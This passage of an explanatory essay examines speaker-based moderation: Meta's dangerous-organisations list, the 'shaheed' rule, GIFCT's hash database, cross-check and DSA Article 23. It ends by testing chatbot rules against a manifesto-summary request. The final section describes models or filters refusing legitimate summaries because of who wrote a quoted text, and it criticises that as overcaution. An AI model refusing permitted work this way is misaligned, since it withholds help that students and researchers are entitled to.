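This kind of selection distorts the data even when every label is correct. Yee and colleagues explain that the selection brought in too many abusive tweets containing certain words and too few harmless ones, so the next filter could learn to associate those words with abuse and select even more such tweets. Annotating only flagged accounts would also miss harmful posts by reputable speakers.

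A builder can limit both problems by drawing part of the sample from unflagged accounts and weighting each labelled post by how many posts it represents. Suppose annotators label 500 of the 10,000 posts from flagged accounts and 500 of the 90,000 from unflagged accounts. Each labelled post in the first group counts 20 times and each in the second counts 180 times. If annotators find 100 harmful posts in the first group and five in the second, the weighted totals are 2,000 and 900, which match the true numbers. But the second total depends on just five posts, so the builder would need to label many more posts from unflagged accounts to learn what harmful posts by reputable speakers look like.

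## Content rules that judge by speaker

When moderators' decisions become training labels, the labels reflect any flaws in the rules the moderators followed, and some of those rules refer to the speaker. If a rule forbids everything a certain group publishes, any post by that group breaks the rule, regardless of its content. A classifier could enforce such a rule perfectly and still remove a great deal of harmless speech.

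Platforms use a speaker's reputation in quite different ways, as three sets of rules show.

| Rule | What the platform knows first | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's list of dangerous organisations, and an industry database of terrorist files | A group is on a list | Restricts what the group made, and some of what others post about it |
| Meta's cross-check programme | An account is prominent or sensitive | Reviews its posts again before removing them |
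| Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act | An account has often posted illegal content | Suspends the account for a time |

A platform that uses an organisation list judges a text by who said it. Under cross-check, the platform uses the speaker's identity to judge how serious a mistake would be. Article 23 requires a platform to find illegal posts before it can act against an account, so the platform judges the speaker by the texts.

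### Meta's list of dangerous organisations

Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* policy for Facebook and Instagram divides listed groups and people into two tiers. Tier 1 covers terrorist, hate and criminal organisations, including those the US government has designated as foreign terrorist organisations, global terrorists or drug kingpins. Tier 2 covers armed groups that fight soldiers without intentionally targeting civilians, and groups that prepare for violence or repeatedly post hate. Meta doesn't allow groups or people in either tier to have a presence on the platforms.

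Meta judges other people's posts about these groups partly by content. It removes "glorification", such as defending a group's violence or celebrating it as an achievement, and allows news reports, neutral discussion and condemnation. But it counts quoting a Tier 1 group as support unless a caption adds reporting, discussion or condemnation. Suppose someone posts, without comment, an armed group's announcement that a road will close. Under the published rule, Meta would remove the post if the group is in Tier 1 but not if it is in Tier 2. When a user's intention is unclear, Meta removes the post by default.

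Meta doesn't publish the list. It showed the Tier 1 names to its Oversight Board, whose *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”* (2024) describes the list as at least as extensive as the US lists it draws on. In 2022 Meta added fewer than 1,000 entities and used its removal process fewer than ten times. According to Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed”* (2024), a group can come off the list only if it has given up violence and hate, is not a symbol of them, and is not under any of the three US designations, so a reformed group stays on the list as long as any of those designations remains.

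A case from Syria shows that a speaker's status can change while the text stays the same. Meta's *Posts Sharing Speeches in Syrian Conflict* (2025) describes a post quoting Ahmed al-Sharaa, leader of the armed group Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), who later became Syria's interim president. Al-Sharaa praised fighters for releasing prisoners and urged them to keep fighting. Meta removed this post and another related to HTS. In July 2025, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced in *Revoking The Foreign Terrorist Organization Designation Of Hay’at Tahrir Al-Sham* that the US would drop one of its designations of the group. This removed one reason for listing al-Sharaa without making his speech any more or less dangerous.

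The Oversight Board overturned both removals in October 2025, in *Posts Sharing Speeches in Syrian Conflict*. It told Meta to restore the posts under an exception for newsworthy content, which suggests that they still broke the ordinary rule. The speech urged people to fight, so a rule against incitement might also have covered it. But according to the Board's summary, Meta allows calls for violence against listed groups and forbids them against regular armies, however either side behaves. In Syria, a user could call for attacks on HTS but not on the government's army. The Board recommended a crisis measure that would let Meta suspend its ban on sharing information from listed groups involved in a conflict.

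### A shared database of terrorist files

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), whose members are technology companies, runs a database that helps them find terrorist material. As GIFCT explains, the database holds hashes, which are numbers computed from a video, image or document. Some hashes match only exact copies of a file, while perceptual hashes also match files that look similar. Once one company adds a video's hash, the others can look for the video on their own services without sharing user data.

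At first the database accepted only images and videos produced by people or groups on a UN Security Council sanctions list. Companies defined terrorism differently, and the list gave them a common baseline. Nearly all the hashes came from material related to al-Qaeda, the Taliban, Islamic State and other UN-listed groups, according to GIFCT (2021). Manifestos by far-right attackers incite violence, but they didn't qualify because the attackers weren't on the list. Excluding them for that reason is the same error as labelling a threat harmless because the account that posted it was never banned. GNET (2021), GIFCT's research network, points out that even an unbiased UN list could bias the database, since it includes only those whom countries have agreed to sanction.

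GIFCT has since widened the criteria. After the 2019 attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, it began accepting footage that attackers film of their own violence, and it later added their manifestos, branded propaganda and links. GIFCT's *Defining Terrorism and Violent Extremism* says that labels can now refer to a UN-listed entity, a particular attack, or a kind of behaviour, such as recruitment or giving instructions. Behavioural labels bring the database closer to judging content, although the criteria still depend partly on who produced it. According to VOX-Pol's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, GIFCT planned further changes during 2025 to make the database more accurate and transparent.

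A supporter, a journalist and a researcher could all upload the same video for different reasons, and the hash would match each time, so GIFCT leaves each member to decide what to do about a match. Still, neither hash matching nor a domain blocklist can end up blocking ordinary religious words, as a classifier trained on the same files might.

### How one word spread the effects of the list

The Arabic word "shaheed" is often translated as "martyr", but people also use it for victims of accidents, wars and terrorist attacks, and as a personal name. For years, Meta removed every post it found that applied the word to someone on its list, even in news, neutral discussion or condemnation. Meta told the Oversight Board that "shaheed" probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

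The Board gives examples of posts that the rule would remove even though they don't celebrate violence. A resident might complain about the condition of a road whose name includes the honorific and the name of a listed person. A human rights defender might use the honorific while condemning the state's execution of a listed person.

Each removal also brought a severe strike, which leads to suspension sooner than an ordinary one. A listed person's reputation could therefore damage the record of someone who merely mentioned that person. The rule may also have affected Meta's classifiers, which Meta trains on reviewers' decisions. If posts removed under this rule went into the training data as violations, a classifier could learn to treat "shaheed" as a sign of terrorism regardless of whom it referred to. The Board thought that, in enforcement generally, the blanket rule encouraged mistaken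 removals of posts about people who were not on the list.

After the Hamas attacks of October 2023 and Israel's military response, the Board commissioned a study of more than 12,000 public posts containing the word. Only two supported Hamas, and nearly all described Palestinian casualties without mentioning any listed person or group. This is good evidence that the word alone is a poor sign of support for terrorism. The study doesn't show how often Meta's rule was wrong, because the rule applied only to posts about listed people, and the researchers couldn't see posts that Meta had already removed.

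The Board recommended that Meta stop treating the word "shaheed" as a violation by itself. Meta would still remove a post that uses it for a listed person if the post also shows a weapon, states an intention to use or carry one, or refers to an attack on Meta's list of violent events. Even then, Meta would allow news, neutral discussion and condemnation. Posts that glorify violence would remain forbidden.

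A minority of the Board disagreed. Some argued that terrorist organisations do use the word to glorify killers, which can help them recruit, and that this danger justified the ban even though it restricted free expression. Others noted that nobody had adequate data on either the harm or the mistaken removals, and preferred to err on the side of safety. The lack of data is a fair objection to both positions. The Oversight Board later wrote that the ban had led to unfair removals for millions of users, but its opinion includes no measurement of how many were affected.

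Meta tested the proposed rule on real posts from countries where the word is common. In July 2024, Meta agreed to adopt it in full, saying the three signals caught the most potentially harmful content without restricting speech disproportionately. Meta published no error rates from the test, so outsiders can't tell how much harmful content the old rule caught that the new one would miss.

### Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021

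In a 2022 human rights review, the consultancy BSR examined the wider effects of Meta's policies during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. Meta commissioned the review and gave BSR access to internal data. BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and that its systems proactively detected possible violations at a much higher rate in Arabic than in Hebrew. Meta had also missed more violations in Hebrew, according to the review.

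BSR attributed much of the difference in detection to two causes: Meta's policies incorporated legal obligations concerning designated terrorist organisations, and Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. BSR also suggested that the Arabic classifiers might make more errors on Palestinian Arabic, and that posts might have gone to reviewers who didn't understand their dialect. The review therefore doesn't show how much of the disparity came from the list alone. BSR also couldn't determine the correct removal rates, because nobody had measured how common violations were in Israel and Palestine.

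The review does explain why Instagram blocked #AlAqsa, the mosque hashtag mentioned earlier. A contractor's employee was copying terms from an updated US Treasury list, which included the Al Aqsa Brigade, and added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. A government's judgement about one armed group thus led Instagram to block a mosque's name without anyone reading the posts.

Mistaken removals also left users with strikes, which made their later posts harder to find. Users who didn't appeal kept the strikes. The Free Speech Project's *Report finds Facebook censored Free Speech rights of Palestinian users* notes that BSR found no intentional bias, but BSR did identify unintentional bias against Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users.

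In its final update on the review, Meta (2025) reports that it has carried out 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations. Since November 2024, a new system has sent Arabic posts to the reviewers most likely to understand their dialect. Meta expects this to reduce errors, but the update gives no error rates before or after the change. Meta also decided not to track how much hateful content targets each protected group, citing limited resources. Without those figures, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether Meta misses more hatred of some groups than of others.

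### The case for lists

A list lets a company act on a new designation at once, without waiting for its moderators to agree on a definition of terrorism. Moderators in different countries also reach the same answer when they use a fixed list. Meta told the Oversight Board that its main practical concern about a more contextual rule was whether moderators could apply it to so many posts. If moderators often disagree about context, using a list could in some cases be fairer than asking them to judge it.

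Many companies also follow government terrorist lists to meet their legal obligations, since designations can carry criminal and financial penalties, according to GIFCT's *Risk Mitigation in Applying Government Terrorist Designation Lists*. GIFCT also argues that designations help governments and platforms disrupt dangerous groups. Its example is the Proud Boys, whose Canadian chapters dissolved after Canada put the group on its terrorist list in 2021. That is better evidence for the effect of criminal law than for the effect of removing posts.

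As with news outlets, a list is most defensible when the decision is about the source, such as whether it may have an account. A group that organises killings shouldn't be able to recruit through an official page. A list can also be a good guide to content if the source publishes little except propaganda. It is a much worse guide when a listed group governs territory, because governments also make announcements about schools and roads. In one earlier case, Meta removed an Urdu-language newspaper's post about the Taliban's plans to reopen education to women and girls, and the Oversight Board overturned the removal.

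The quality of a list also depends on who compiled it. GIFCT says most government lists since the September 2001 attacks have concentrated on Islamist groups. Some governments have listed journalists, activists or opposition parties. After the US designated Iran's Revolutionary Guard in 2019, Iran designated the US military. A platform that followed every government's list would have to stop each side from praising its own soldiers. GIFCT recommends comparing several lists and favouring those with clear criteria and procedures.

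These questions still matter after Meta's retreat from automated moderation because software will continue to enforce its rules about terrorist organisations. In January 2025, Meta said it would rely less on automated scanning overall and focus it on serious violations such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*.

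### Extra review for prominent accounts

Reputation can also protect a speaker. When Meta's systems flag a post by an ordinary user, Meta usually removes it quickly. If the poster is on a cross-check list, people review the post again before Meta decides whether to remove it. According to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*, those eligible include politicians, journalists, human rights defenders, large publishers and valuable advertisers. About 660,000 users and other entities were on the lists in October 2021. Until September 2020, most Meta employees could add names.

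The Oversight Board found in *Meta's cross-check program* (2022) that posts by users on the cross-check list were much more likely to reach reviewers who could apply all of Meta's exceptions. These posts also stayed up during the review, which took more than five days on average. Meta says that the same rules apply to everyone and that cross-check only makes their enforcement more accurate, but it gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether accuracy improved.

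A speaker's prominence is a good reason to review a post quickly, but a poor reason to leave it up during the review. Suppose 5% of the posts that Meta first marks for removal are harmless, and a celebrity's post would get a million views during the review. Removing such posts immediately would prevent an average of 50,000 views of harmless content per post, while leaving them up would allow an average of 950,000 views of content that breaks the rules. For someone whose post would get 1,000 views, the averages are 50 and 950. A larger audience multiplies both numbers equally, so it doesn't change which choice is better.

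Whether removing a post or leaving it up does more harm can depend on the kind of speech. Losing a journalist's video of an attack for five days may matter more than letting people see a mildly offensive joke. The Board's recommendations reflect this difference. It asked Meta to prioritize speech that matters for human rights over business partners' posts, and to remove or hide apparent severe violations while reviewing them.

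Meta has since moved partly away from lists of names. Any user's post can now qualify for extra review, based on factors such as its topic, its likely audience and the probability that the first decision was wrong. Meta still uses lists too. In its report to the Board on the second half of 2025, Meta says that regional teams can nominate accounts for protection before important local events and flag persistent rule-breakers for removal from the lists. At the time of the report, Meta had built tools to measure the programme's errors but hadn't published the results because it was still checking them.

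### Suspending an account for what it posted

Article 23 of the EU's *Digital Services Act* (2022) bases suspensions on users' posts instead of a list. Online platforms must suspend users who frequently post "manifestly illegal" content, but only after a warning and only for a reasonable period. Content is manifestly illegal if a layperson could see that it is illegal without detailed analysis, so borderline posts shouldn't count.

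The platform must consider the number of illegal posts, their share of everything the user posted, their seriousness and, if possible, the user's intention. The share matters a lot because ten illegal posts are half the output of someone who posted 20 times, but only 0.1% of the output of a forum that posted 10,000 times. Under the same article, if someone often submits manifestly unfounded complaints, the platform must stop processing that person's complaints for a while, again after a warning.

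This design is only as fair as the findings it counts, and the earlier calculation showed that counting strikes can magnify a classifier's bias against a dialect. Requiring content to be manifestly illegal should help, but a platform that uses a biased classifier to find such content could still suspend the wrong people.

A suspension under Article 23 doesn't make the account's other posts illegal. A builder who later labels everything from suspended accounts as harmful reverses the inference from posts to account, and the law doesn't support that.

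### Testing an AI model's rules with a manifesto

AI developers face similar choices when they write rules for their models. A rule can consider who wrote the text a user quotes, who is asking, or what the model would write in answer. Suppose a student pastes a listed terrorist group's manifesto into a chatbot and asks for a summary of its arguments for a research project. The table compares simplified rules of each kind for this request and some variations on it.

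| Request | Rule about the author quoted | Rule about the requester | Rule about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student wants a summary of a listed group's manifesto | Refuse | Depends on the student's record or credentials | Summarise |
| A student wants a summary of the same text with the group's name removed | Summarise, unless the model recognises the text | Depends on the student's record or credentials | Summarise |
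| A professor wants the manifesto rewritten as a recruitment leaflet | Refuse | Write the leaflet, if credentials are enough | Refuse |
| A student wants a leaflet based on an unlisted attacker's manifesto | Write the leaflet | Depends on the student's record or credentials | Refuse |

Only the rule about the answer consistently separates explaining a manifesto from spreading its message. A useful summary would attribute the claims to the group, explain how it justifies violence and leave out any instructions for an attack. Meta's policy similarly allows neutral discussion of a listed group, but requires users to make their purpose clear.

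A safety filter could still block the request before the model answers. If the manifesto has 5,000 words and the instruction has 15, nearly all of the filter's input comes from the terrorist group. A classifier like De Smedt and colleagues' is meant to flag jihadist manifestos, but blocking whatever it flags would stop a historian as well as a recruiter. A developer can reduce this problem by having the filter distinguish quoted material from the user's instruction and by screening the answer separately.

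Who is asking should matter in some cases. If the manifesto contains instructions for making a weapon, a developer might give them only to specialists whose identity it has checked. The developer may also be legally barred from serving a listed group as a customer. Neither reason justifies withholding the group's political arguments from everyone else. Anyone can claim to be a researcher, so the claim is weak evidence, but people shouldn't need to make it to get an ordinary summary.

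Developers can test for this by changing one part of the request at a time. A summary should change little when they replace the listed group with an unlisted one, or the student with a journalist, but the response should change a lot when they replace "summarise" with "make this more persuasive to recruits". Germani and Spitale found that naming a speaker's country changed models' agreement with identical statements, which is a good reason to run the test instead of assuming that a model will follow its written rules.

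### What the evidence supports

Platforms and AI developers should define harm by what a text does, such as threatening people, recruiting for a violent group or giving instructions for an attack. They can still use lists to decide who may have an account and which posts to review first. The new rule for "shaheed" shows that a large platform can rely on signs in the post instead of a presumption about the speaker. Where the law requires a platform to follow a list, the platform should disclose this so that users know whether it removed a post for its content or its source.

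Lists also need regular checks, because groups change and governments make mistakes. Meta agreed to audit its list and remove entries that no longer meet its criteria. But it declined to publish even the number of entries in each tier, saying people might misinterpret the figures without the full list. Naming every group could be risky, including for Meta's staff, but yearly totals of additions and removals would reveal little about any one group.

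Every training label should have a record of who or what assigned it, when, and under which version of the rules. When Meta changed its approach to "shaheed", many earlier removals became poor examples of harm. A developer with these records could find those examples and have people judge them again. GIFCT's database is a partial model, because its labels distinguish a listed entity from a type of behaviour and members can record disagreement.

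Platforms should also publish error rates by language, dialect and the group a post mentions, covering both wrongly removed posts and missed harm. The Oversight Board asked Meta to publish results for its policy on dangerous organisations that people could compare across languages or regions. Meta says it measures accuracy but doesn't intend to share such a breakdown. The EU's *Digital Services Act* requires very large platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official EU language. But Arabic isn't an official EU language, and a single figure for English could hide the errors on African American English. The hand-labelled random samples described in the previous section would provide the missing figures.

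Finally, people need a way to appeal both the removal of a post and the strike that comes with it. Under the Act, users in the EU have at least six months to complain to a platform for free, and the platform can't decide the complaint by automated means alone. But appeals correct errors only for those who make them, as BSR found with the strikes from May 2021. When a platform discovers that a rule or classifier was wrong, it should find everyone affected, restore their posts and cancel their strikes, whether or not they appealed. It should also remove the mistaken labels from its training data, or the next classifier may repeat the error.
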